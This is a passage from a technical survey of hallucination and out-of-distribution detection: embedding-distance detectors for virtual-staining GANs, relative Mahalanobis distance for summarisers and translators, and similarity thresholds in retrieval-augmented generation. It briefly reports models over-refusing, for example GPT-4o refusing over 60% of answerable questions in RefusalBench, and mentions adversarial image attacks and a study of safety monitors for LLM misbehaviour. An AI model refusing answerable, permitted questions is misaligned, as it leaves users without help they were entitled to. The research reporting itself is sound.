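Changing the exponent γ can change which patch ranks as more suspect. Suppose patch A has a distance of 0.30 and an embedding of length 10, while patch B has a distance of 0.25 and a length of 5. With γ = 0, length has no effect and A is more suspect. With γ = −1, the scores are 0.03 for A and 0.05 for B, so B is more suspect. Embedding length tracks familiarity in image classifiers, but Oh and colleagues had no evidence that it does in virtual staining, so they chose γ from the data.

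They also tuned the layer, k and the pruning level, trying all 4,920 combinations of five layers, six values of k from 1 to 200, four pruning levels and 41 values of γ. They kept the combination that best ranked the patches set aside for tuning. These patches include badly stained ones, so the search needs no artificial OOD examples. The search took 97 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### How the ranking is scored

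Similarity to the real stain is a matter of degree, so no natural cutoff separates hallucinated patches from good ones. Oh and colleagues therefore measure how well a detector ranks patches, by rejecting the most suspect ones first and tracking the average similarity of those that remain.

Suppose four generated patches have similarities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A perfect detector rejects them in that order. An imperfect one rejects the 0.4 patch first, then the 0.6 patch, then the 0.2 patch. The table gives the average similarity of the remaining patches.

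| Patches rejected | Random order | Perfect detector | Imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The score is the detector's gain over random rejection, expressed as a percentage of the perfect detector's gain. Here it is (0.583 − 0.50)/(0.65 − 0.50), or about 56. Random rejection scores 0, a perfect ranking scores 100, and a detector that tends to reject the better patches scores below 0.

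Oh and colleagues average this score over the three similarity measures. In the prostate experiment, any two of the measures ranked only about 70% to 75% of patch pairs in the same order. No detector could match all three rankings, so the highest possible average is below 100.

### Results on 140 GANs

Oh and colleagues tested seven staining tasks, including the prostate task. Two others predicted the immune cell markers CD3 and CD8 from kidney cancer tissue with a fluorescent dye. The remaining four predicted stains for the proteins ER, HER2, PR and Ki67 from H&E images of breast cancer. For each task they trained two GAN designs ten times each, for a total of 140 GANs. The table averages the two designs.

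| Task | Nearest neighbour | Without pruning | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, H&E | 43.3 | 19.9 | −16.8 |
| Kidney, CD3 | 50.3 | 48.9 | −7.6 |
| Kidney, CD8 | 39.6 | 37.3 | 4.1 |
| Breast, ER | 65.7 | 44.8 | 1.8 |
| Breast, HER2 | 47.2 | 33.3 | 7.5 |
| Breast, PR | 63.3 | 49.4 | −8.2 |
| Breast, Ki67 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 14.4 |
| Average | 52.4 | 40.1 | −0.7 |

The nearest-neighbour detector therefore achieved about half the improvement that a perfect ranking would have. This figure does not give a detection or false-alarm rate, so a hospital would still have to choose a threshold and measure both.

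Pruning made a large difference on the prostate and breast tasks but very little on the kidney tasks. The search always chose the strictest pruning level available, so an even stricter one might work better. Most detectors kept their accuracy with only 100 to 200 calibration patches, which left fewer than 50 in the store, but the prostate detector needed about 1,000 calibration patches.

The other settings varied from one GAN to the next. The last layer usually worked best, but early layers sometimes did better on the kidney tasks. Fixing the layer, k or γ at its most common value lowered the average by 1 to 4 points. Ignoring the length of the embedding lowered it to 47.8. Replacing the nearest-neighbour distance with a Gaussian mixture gave 48.9, so the choice of distance seems to matter less than what to store.

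An alternative is a deep ensemble, in which engineers train the same design several times from different random starting points and treat disagreement between the outputs as a warning. This suits the second source of hallucination, since networks that fit the data equally well should disagree where the data leave the answer open. But the networks may also make the same mistake, and ten of them require ten times the training. A ten-member ensemble scored 42.4 on average, behind the nearest-neighbour detector. It did slightly better than the detector, 35.2 against 33.4, when Oh and colleagues judged the outputs with measures based on pathology features. The nearest-neighbour detector's lead therefore depends on how one defines a good stain, but it takes much less computation to run.

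### Why the discriminator misses realistic errors

A GAN's discriminator might seem an obvious detector, but its average score was no better than random rejection.

An image can look real without matching the patient, as with added tumours in brain scans. If the GAN generates healthy glands where the real slide has cancer, even an ideal judge of realism would accept the image.

Real discriminators are also unstable, and their usefulness depends on when training stops. For one design, the scores had a standard deviation of 46 points across GANs that differed only in their random starting point. On the prostate task, the discriminators of one design averaged −33, which means they tended to rate the worse images higher.

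In *Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images*, Ounissi, Sarbout and colleagues (2025) use the discriminators in a staining system for Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, to produce a map that rates each part of an image from 0 (anomaly) to 1 (authentic). They applied it to 47,984 tiles from 2,022 real H&E slides and measured how much the ratings varied within each tile. Tiles whose variation fell outside an acceptable range were mostly background or badly degraded. In other examples, the map highlighted contamination and marks that resembled water droplets.

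This is a reasonable check on the quality of input slides, but Oh and colleagues object to using it as a test of hallucination detection. If the GAN can stain a damaged slide correctly, flagging that slide is a false alarm. Ounissi and colleagues also apply the map to generated stains, but their evidence is a single illustration of it highlighting a staining error, which gives little indication of how many errors the map would miss.

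Oh and colleagues also tested two reconstruction methods, which translate the generated stain back into the original type of image and measure how much the result differs from the input. A version of f-AnoGAN, which compares pixels, scored 3.3, and ALAD, which compares features, scored −3.8. Both figures cover only the four breast tasks with CycleGAN, which already includes a reverse network. The nearest-neighbour detector averaged 64.0 on the same GANs. Reconstruction has the weakness described for brain scans, where a reverse network can recover the input even when the generated image is wrong.

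### Damaged and manipulated images

Oh and colleagues then tested the detectors on inputs unlike those used for tuning. In the first test they damaged the images, for example with blur, colour changes or bubble marks. In the second they made adversarial images, using a program that repeatedly calculated which small pixel changes would most increase the error in the generated stain and then applied them. Some attacks limited each pixel's change to about 3% of the brightness range.

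A good detector should rank such images by the quality of the GAN's staining rather than flag them all, because the GAN still stains some of them well. The nearest-neighbour detector's average fell from 52.4 on ordinary test images to 49.6 on damaged ones and 44.9 on adversarial ones. The discriminator scored −3.2 on the damaged images.

The detector therefore remained useful on inputs its tuning did not cover. However, the attacks were designed only to spoil the stain. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to keep the embedding close to the stored examples, which would be a harder test.

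### Whether the score matches a pathologist's judgement

All these results depend on similarity measures that were not designed for diagnosis. *Pathology-Guided Virtual Staining Metric for Evaluation and Training* argues that conventional measures often fail to capture the diagnostic quality of a virtual stain. LPIPS, one of the three measures used here, missed small false structures in Kim and colleagues' study of brain scans. A detector tuned on such a measure may miss the same errors.

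For the breast tasks, the reference image shows a neighbouring slice of tissue, because the laboratory did not stain the same slice twice. Low similarity between the virtual and real stains may therefore reflect a difference between the slices instead of a hallucination. The detector got its highest scores on three of these four tasks, so some of its success there may come from predicting which patches are hard to match. A real slide may also contain a fold or a speck of dirt that is not in the input, which makes a good virtual stain look wrong.

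Oh and colleagues therefore asked a pathologist to compare patches from the prostate task with their real stains, without knowing the detector's scores. In each of 22 trials, the pathologist saw one virtual stain from the best 10% of scores and one from the worst 10%, and judged which looked more hallucinated. Agreement with the detector counted as +1, disagreement as −1 and a tie as 0. The average was 0.41, so there were about nine more agreements than disagreements.

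This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from one pathologist and one task, and the comparison used only extreme scores, which should be the easiest to tell apart. Oh and colleagues attribute some of the disagreements to the similarity measure and others to the detector's failure to predict that measure.

### Better GANs can be harder to monitor

Oh and colleagues compared the 20 GANs for each task and often found that those that hallucinated less were harder to monitor. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. With PSNR as the measure of quality, τ between average image quality and the detector's score was −0.54 for CD3 and −0.63 for ER. None of the five best GANs by quality was among the five easiest to monitor.

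They tentatively suggest that better GANs produce more tightly packed embeddings, which may prevent some extreme errors but also leaves less distance between good and bad patches. The other types of detector they tried did not solve the problem. Each comparison involved only two GAN designs, so part of the correlation may reflect a difference between those two.

A GAN with a lower score can be just as safe as one with a higher score, because the score is relative to what a perfect detector could achieve with the same GAN. Suppose GAN A has an average similarity of 0.60, which perfect rejection would raise to 0.70, while GAN B has 0.50, which perfect rejection would raise to 0.65. If the detector scores 30 on A and 60 on B, the accepted images average 0.63 for A and 0.59 for B, so A gives better images even though it is harder to monitor. Developers should report both average quality and the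 detector's score, as Oh and colleagues recommend, but hospitals should probably choose between GANs by the quality of the images that remain after rejection.

### A detector that repeats the staining

Huang and colleagues report much higher figures for a rival detector called AQuA. It works on GANs that turn the natural fluorescence of unstained kidney or lung tissue into H&E images. One network generates the stain, and another turns a stained image back into a fluorescence image. Starting from the virtual stain being checked, AQuA alternates between the two networks until it has five images of each kind, including the original pair. Small inconsistencies tend to build up, which should make them easier to detect. Several classifiers examine the whole sequence, and AQuA averages their scores.

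Unlike the reconstruction scores above, these classifiers learn from examples of acceptable and unacceptable stains. Huang and colleagues took the examples from versions of a GAN saved at different stages of training. They labelled every image from early versions bad and every image from fully trained versions good, and left out versions near the boundary between the two groups.

AQuA had an accuracy and a detection rate of 99.8% on 988 kidney images from three patients. On 2,412 lung images from one patient, its accuracy was 97.8% and its detection rate was 99.5%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%. It also rejected images from GANs that had trained on too little data, a kind of failure it had not been trained on.

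Huang and colleagues then compared AQuA with three pathologists who did not have the real stains. Among the images on which all three pathologists agreed, AQuA rejected all 61 kidney and 40 lung images from the undertrained GANs. The pathologists accepted some of these, including kidney stains with several nuclei missing. This supports the claim that realistic errors can mislead experts, but the comparison left out the 174 of 400 images on which the pathologists disagreed.

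Oh and colleagues object to the labels. Undertrained GANs hallucinate more often, but a well-trained GAN also hallucinates, and those are the errors a hospital would need to catch. A classifier could score almost perfectly by learning the general look of an undertrained GAN's images without detecting any individual hallucination. Huang and colleagues also propose averaging the scores of several images to decide whether to approve a whole GAN, and the labels suit that use better. In a test on ten GANs, averaging separated the good from the poor with as few as two images from each.

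Oh and colleagues also point out that repeated translation is slow and requires a reverse network, which many GANs lack. AQuA takes one or two seconds per image. Their detector adds less than a millisecond per 100 patches, but its patches are much smaller. However, they did not test AQuA, and the poor results of f-AnoGAN and ALAD don't show that a trained classifier would fail on the same tasks.

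The two groups also disagree about what counts as evidence. Huang and colleagues found that PSNR and similar measures could not separate images from good and poor GANs, even when the real stain was available for comparison. They blame the measures, one of which Oh and colleagues use to define hallucination. The result could equally mean that a GAN's stage of training does not reliably indicate which of its images are wrong.

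One lung image illustrates the problem with the labels. It consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, which were rare in AQuA's training data. The pathologists rejected the image but AQuA accepted it, and the test counted AQuA's answer as correct because the image came from a fully trained GAN.

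## A summariser and a translator that decline unfamiliar texts

Embedding distances can also be used on text. Ren, Luo and colleagues at Google Research used them in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) to decide when a summariser or translator should withhold its output. They measured separately how well a distance detects unfamiliar texts and how well it predicts bad outputs, and got quite different results.

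The summariser was PEGASUS, a language model further trained on BBC news articles paired with short summaries. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it sometimes gave the summary "All images are copyrighted." One of these articles was about a man who jumped into a creek in his underwear to escape the police, and another was about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. This is a hallucination in the sense that the source does not support the output. Human raters gave the summary 1 out of 5 for both articles.

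### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

An obvious way to detect unfamiliar texts is to check whether the model assigns low probabilities to its own output. Perplexity measures this. For an input x and an output of T tokens y₁, …, y_T,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)).

The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 1/2, and 4 if every token had a probability of 1/4. A high perplexity should therefore mean high uncertainty about the next token.

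On CNN/Daily Mail articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, worse than guessing. The summariser tended to assign higher probabilities to its summaries of these articles than to those of BBC articles, much as image density models assign higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. One possible reason is that the summariser copied from the CNN/Daily Mail articles, since copied text is easy to predict one token at a time. Ren and colleagues print three CNN/Daily Mail summaries that their method rated as good, and all three contain sentences taken almost word for word from the article.

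### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The summariser has an encoder, which processes the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. Each produces a list of numbers for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged the encoder's lists to get an input embedding and the decoder's lists to get an output embedding.

The Mahalanobis distance for image classifiers relies on categories, which articles and summaries do not have, so Ren and colleagues fitted one bell-shaped cloud to the input embeddings of 10,000 BBC articles and another to the embeddings of the human-written summaries. They then subtracted the distance to a background cloud:

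RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z),

where MD is the distance to the training texts and MD₀ is the distance to C4, a broad collection of English web pages. A positive value means that the text is closer to the web in general than to BBC news. For output embeddings, the background consists of summaries that the model itself generated from web pages, so nobody has to write any.

Subtracting the background distance helps with texts that are unusual for reasons unrelated to their source. Suppose a BBC article full of football scores has a distance of 90 from the training texts and 95 from the background, while a CNN article has distances of 85 and 80. The BBC article is more suspect by plain distance. The relative distances are −5 for the BBC article and +5 for the CNN article, so the CNN article is more suspect after subtraction.

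Relative Mahalanobis distance partly answers the objection from Li and colleagues that a density model estimates only one of the two densities needed, because it is, up to constants, the logarithm of the ratio between the two. Li and colleagues also object that the version for image classifiers estimates both densities from familiar data. Ren and colleagues estimate the background density from outside data, but they have to assume that unfamiliar texts resemble ordinary web pages.

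### Detecting unfamiliar articles

The table gives AUROCs for separating four other collections from BBC articles. Newsroom contains articles from 38 news publishers. The classifier in the last row is a logistic regression trained to separate the embeddings of BBC texts from those of background texts.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail (near-OOD) | Newsroom (near-OOD) | Reddit stories (far-OOD) | Casual chats (far-OOD) |
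|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Output nearest-neighbour distance | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| Output Mahalanobis distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier on output embeddings | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The relative distance detected chats and Reddit stories almost perfectly and also did well on news from other publishers. The nearest-neighbour detector used settings chosen for images, so better tuning might have improved it.

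Relative distance worked less well on input embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.828 on CNN/Daily Mail. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from human-written ones. They also traced high scores to particular sentences by removing one sentence at a time. In one news article, these were embedded tweets with emojis.

### Legal texts that the detectors accepted

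The second model translated English into French. Ren and colleagues trained it on a public collection from a 2015 translation workshop and tested it on texts from other collections. They measured quality with BLEURT, a program that scores a translation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human one. The table shows most of the collections, from best translated to worst.

| Texts | AUROC, input relative distance | AUROC, perplexity | Translation quality |
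|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.781 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.570 | 0.731 |
| Familiar texts held out from training | – | – | 0.674 |
| Medical | 0.840 | 0.363 | 0.643 |
| Information technology | 0.959 | 0.343 | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.633 | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.359 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.657 | 0.491 |

None of the scores reliably distinguished the legal texts from familiar ones. The highest AUROC was 0.511, for plain input distance. To find out why, Ren and colleagues compared each collection's vocabulary with the training data. They found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also appeared in the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out familiar texts. The legal texts also shared many longer word sequences with the training data.

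The legal texts therefore counted as OOD because they came from another collection, although their wording was close to the model's training data. This probably explains why the detectors accepted them and the model translated them well. Accepting them lowers the AUROC, but a translation service that rejected them would have withheld its best translations.

The opposite problem occurred with news from 2014. The relative distance tended to mark it as unfamiliar, but the model translated it about as well as familiar texts. Its translations scored slightly better on BLEURT and slightly worse on BLEU, an older measure based on shared word sequences.

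### Predicting a bad summary

To test whether the scores predicted quality, Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives Kendall's τ between each score and the ratings, with signs set so that a positive figure means that summaries with more suspect scores tended to get lower ratings.

| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Casual chats | All four |
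|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Output relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Classifier on output embeddings | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Regression on perplexity and distances | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

On BBC articles, the relative distance barely correlated with the ratings. Its τ of 0.053 means that, ignoring ties, it ranked the better of two summaries as less suspect about 53% of the time, compared with 63% for perplexity. A program that estimates whether the article supports the summary did better than either, with a τ of 0.337 (see the case of answers drawn from retrieved documents).

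The relative distance did better than perplexity over the four collections combined, but much of this advantage comes from differences between the collections. The average rating was 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN/Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chats. A score that only sorted texts by source would therefore predict quality fairly well, but it would be of very little use to a service that receives only BBC articles.

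The classifier's results are the clearest evidence that detecting unfamiliar texts and predicting bad outputs are different tasks. It was the best at detecting CNN/Daily Mail articles but the worst in this table at predicting quality over all four collections. It gave near-OOD and far-OOD texts similar scores, even though the summariser handled the near-OOD news articles much better than the far-OOD chats.

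Perplexity and distance complement each other, because perplexity is high when the model spreads probability over several continuations and distance is high when the training data contained little similar text. Ren and colleagues combined them with a linear regression fitted on 10% of the data, which gave a τ of 0.422. Simply adding each summary's percentile ranks on perplexity and output distance gave 0.415. But on BBC articles alone, neither combination beat perplexity.

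### Selective generation

Selective generation means showing an output only if its predicted quality is high enough, and abstaining otherwise. Ren and colleagues evaluated each score with a rejection curve, like the one described for the tissue-staining GAN, which plots the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld.

Suppose a summariser has processed five texts. Rank 5 is the most suspect.

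| Text | Human rating | Perplexity rank | Distance rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC article A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| CNN article | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| BBC article B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Reddit story | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Chat | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The average rating is 2.8. Withholding one summary raises it to 3.25 with distance or the sum, because both remove the chat, but only to 3.0 with perplexity, which removes BBC article B. Withholding three raises it to 4.5 with perplexity or the sum but only to 3.5 with distance, because distance ranks the bad summary of BBC article B as the least suspect.

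In the real experiment, the combined scores gave the highest average quality at almost every abstention rate. With the summed ranks, the system withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chats first. It kept nearly all BBC and CNN/Daily Mail summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total, and it kept BBC summaries longest. The two "All images are copyrighted" summaries would have been among the first three CNN/Daily Mail summaries withheld.

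The translator withheld its translations of the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and those of legal and familiar texts last. For translation, distance alone performed worse than perplexity until the system had withheld about 65% of its output. A translation service could hardly abstain that often, so it would need to use perplexity as well.

### A repeat of the experiments in 2026

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, ran similar experiments with the same types of model. Perplexity was again worse than guessing on CNN/Daily Mail, with an AUROC of 0.417. In translation, however, its AUROC on information technology texts was 0.913, compared with 0.343 in 2022. The AUROC for plain output distance on CNN/Daily Mail fell from 0.944 to 0.627. Details of training and fitting evidently matter a great deal, so neither set of figures reliably predicts how a new system would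 perform.

Hofmann and colleagues argue that averaging the tokens discards useful information. In their toy example, each familiar text has two tokens, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

Their detector instead learns which tokens to weight most. Using input embeddings and a cut-off that flags 5% of familiar texts, it missed 12.9% of CNN/Daily Mail articles, while plain Mahalanobis distance missed 92.2%. On translation it still missed about 70% of unfamiliar texts on average, and its AUROC on legal texts was at most 0.63.

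### What is unfamiliar to a general-purpose model

What counts as unfamiliar is fairly clear for a summariser trained on BBC articles, but much less clear for a general-purpose language model trained on a large part of the web. Hofmann and colleagues note that companies often keep the training data secret, that the data are so broad that out-of-distribution (OOD) examples are hard to find, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which data should count as familiar. *OODBench* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models trained on pictures and text.

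Outsiders cannot easily tell what a model was trained on, either. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examined statistical tests for whether a model's training data included a given benchmark. One test raised false alarms when the texts it compared came from different distributions, and another had too little statistical power to be reliable on collections as small as most benchmarks.

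Some researchers avoid the problem by controlling the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on machine-written stories with essentially no typos, so that a misspelt word would be truly unfamiliar. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety monitors on a restricted dataset. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised the detection rate for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour from 39% to 45%.

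A system can also define familiarity relative to a model's specialised training. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a text's likelihood under a specialised model with its likelihood under the general model it was fine-tuned from. This subtracts a background score, as relative Mahalanobis distance does, and can help a system choose which of the two models should answer a question.

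Even full access to the training data may not help much in detecting hallucinations. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) studied models whose 1.3 trillion training tokens are public, and counted how often the word sequences in each question appeared there. On general-knowledge questions, these counts had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for detecting wrong answers. The probabilities the model assigned to its answer were a better guide. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model was repeating memorised or stock phrases.

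### Embedding distance in general-purpose models

Recent tests of whole-answer distances on general-purpose models have mostly been discouraging. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks and three models. Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. They suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, since it comes from the same model as the correct ones. They tested small models from 2023, so the ranking may differ for current models.

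*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for two newer models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Rejecting answers by their whole-answer distance was usually no better than rejecting them at random. It helped only on school mathematics problems, and even there rejecting answers by their probability worked better.

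They then switched to measuring the distance to tokens from answers known to be good, much as Oh and colleagues stored only well-stained patches. They computed this distance for each token at every layer, and trained a regression to predict an answer's quality from these distances and the answer's probability.

Oh and colleagues used a scale where 0 is random rejection and 100 is perfect. The method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a broad multiple-choice test from 41, with answer probability alone, to 82. The score rose from 38 to 64 on school mathematics, but only from 69 to 70 on trivia. The method added less than 8% to the computing time, whereas methods that compare several sampled answers added at least 315%.

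However, the regression needs examples of good and bad answers, and it did worse on kinds of question missing from its training data. On a test of common misconceptions, its score fell from 35 to 12 when Vazhentsev and colleagues left that test out of the training data, while answer probability alone scored 28. A second version, which combined distance and probability differently, did better, scoring 28 on the same test.

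## Similarity scores for answers drawn from retrieved documents

It is hard to say which texts count as familiar to a general-purpose language model. Many companies avoid this problem by giving the model documents to answer from, such as manuals or tax rules. They can then compare queries and answers with those documents instead of the training data.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A typical system works as follows:

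1. Split the documents into passages, and store an embedding of each one.
2. Compute an embedding of the user's query, and find the passages closest to it.
3. Put those passages into the model's prompt, along with the query and an instruction to answer only from them.
4. Have the model write the answer.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. When answers are drawn from retrieved documents, a hallucination is an answer that those documents do not support, even if it is true.

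Engineers can set a similarity threshold at two points. With a query threshold, the system compares the query with the retrieved passages and abstains if none is close enough. With an answer threshold, the system compares the finished answer with the passages and withholds the answer if their similarity is too low.

### Thresholds on the query

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax-document system that abstains if its best-matching passage scores below a preset similarity threshold. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, also filter passages with fixed thresholds, as Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) note in *The Magnitude Mirage*.

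Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested a query threshold on a small offline computer. They stored 950 passages from 28 articles and asked three kinds of question, 100 of each. They set the threshold so that about 90% of the answerable questions would pass.

| Questions | Average similarity to best passage | Share rejected | AUROC against answerable questions |
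|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the passages | 0.60 | 9% | – |
| On a stored passage that lacks the answer | 0.56 | 28% | 0.68 |
| On articles left out of the collection | 0.44 | 88% | 0.97 |

The threshold caught most questions about missing subjects but few of the unanswerable questions about subjects in the collection. Image detectors had the same difficulty with near-OOD images. Nobody checked the questions in the middle row against all 950 passages, so some may have had an answer in another passage, and the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

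A threshold that works on one collection may not work on another. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) compared three scores for spotting unanswerable questions on subjects the documents covered. On questions from the same source as the first study's, the AUROC was 0.69 for embedding similarity, 0.63 for a network that processes the query and passage together, and 0.86 for a question-answering model's "no answer" score. On a set of web searches, the network did better than the question-answering model, with 0.83 against 0.70. Each of these two did best on the dataset it had trained on.

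Holdcroft and colleagues tested 11 retrieval methods on 28 datasets. They used the top document's similarity score to predict whether the top 25 contained anything relevant. The AUROC was about 0.75 for two of the better methods on ordinary searches. On queries that required logical reasoning, it was between 0.52 and 0.61 for every method, because a document can match a query's subject while failing one of its conditions.

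They got better results from the gap between the top score and a lower one. Suppose the best document scores 0.85 for each of two queries, but the 25th scores 0.60 for one and 0.83 for the other. A fixed threshold on the top score treats both queries the same, although only the first has a document that stands out from the rest.

A language model answered 63.5% of the reasoning queries correctly when it had to answer all of them. Its accuracy was 64.5% when it answered only the half with the highest top scores, and 68.8% when it answered only the half with the largest gaps. Using the gap takes no extra computation, so it seems a better default than a fixed cut-off, but it is a weak signal on such queries.

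### Relevant text that does not contain the answer

A passage can be highly relevant and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

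Language models can judge fairly well whether retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. But models often answered when the text was insufficient, and retrieval made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents helped the models answer more questions correctly.

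Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would also discard correct answers. The models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, by filling gaps from their training or guessing between a few options. The documents don't support these answers, but many users would want them. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised accuracy by 2% to 10% among the answers given.

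Models from 2025 still had trouble with flawed documents. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions or their passages, for example by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. The best of over 30 models correctly refused 73.0% of the time with one passage and 47.4% with several. A refusal counted only if the model named the right flaw, so models noticed problems more often than these figures suggest. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the flawed cases with one passage, but refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

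Simpler tests give better results. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models had to output "No answer" when the evidence was insufficient. Llama 3.1 correctly sorted 83.2% of questions into answerable and unanswerable when it had several passages. Commercial systems differ widely in how often they decline. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three that were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered, but one declined 0.2% of questions and another declined 11.1%.

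A query threshold adds little to a model that already abstains fairly well. In the offline experiment, the largest model declined 77% of the unanswerable questions on covered subjects, counting empty answers as abstentions. Adding the threshold raised this to 84%, but also reduced the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly by 7 percentage points.

### Why one wrong date hardly changes the similarity

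Suppose a passage states, "The bridge opened in 1932 after six years of work." A simple embedding could record only which words a sentence contains. Changing 1932 to 1923 leaves nine of the ten words the same, so the cosine similarity is 0.9. The sentence "Construction took six years, and traffic first crossed in 1932" is true, but it shares only four of its ten words with the passage, for a similarity of 0.4. Any threshold low enough to accept this true sentence also accepts the one with the wrong date.

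Real embeddings also reflect meaning, so the true sentence would score higher than 0.4. But 1923 and 1932 occur in similar contexts, so the false one would also score higher than 0.9.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small embedding model on 8,327 passages. For each passage, a language model wrote a near-copy with one altered fact, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium", and a faithful rewrite in different words. The average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the false copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites. The false copy scored higher than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases.

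The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, which partly explains their lower similarity. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrite had grown least, the false copies were closer on average. A single word can also reverse the meaning of a text without moving its embedding much. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants still had a similarity of 0.98 to the original after "not" was inserted.

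Adeola then trained the model to place faithful rewrites closer than false copies. After training, the false copy was still closer about 71% of the time, and the model had become worse at judging summaries. The correlation between its similarity scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02, probably because it had learned to penalise missing facts, and every summary leaves facts out.

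An answer can be copied word for word from the documents and still be wrong. In the offline experiment by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, the largest model gave 23 substantive answers to unanswerable questions on covered subjects, and 22 of them matched a phrase in a retrieved passage. For example, a passage may name the architect when the question is about the builder. Comparing the answer with the passage, without considering the question, cannot detect this error.

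### Cosine, entailment and token scores

Sinha tested how well an answer threshold detects unsupported answers, using the average of three scores. For each score, a higher value means a more suspect answer:

- The cosine score is 1 − max over d of cos(φ(r), φ(d)), where φ gives the embedding, r is the answer and d is a retrieved document. It is low if the answer is close to at least one document.
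- The entailment score uses a model trained to estimate the probability that one text implies another. For each sentence of the answer, the program finds the document that supports it best. It then takes the probability for the worst-supported sentence and subtracts it from 1. If an answer has two sentences with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.90.
- The token score is the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents, where "similar" means a similarity of at least 0.3.

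The entailment score is the most promising in principle, because a single unsupported sentence raises it. The wrong date in the bridge example would probably pass the token score check, since the passage contains a similar token.

### Conformal calibration

Sinha chose the threshold by split conformal calibration, a statistical method that can guarantee a detection rate without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. It requires a set of answers that are known to be false and that the detector has not trained on:

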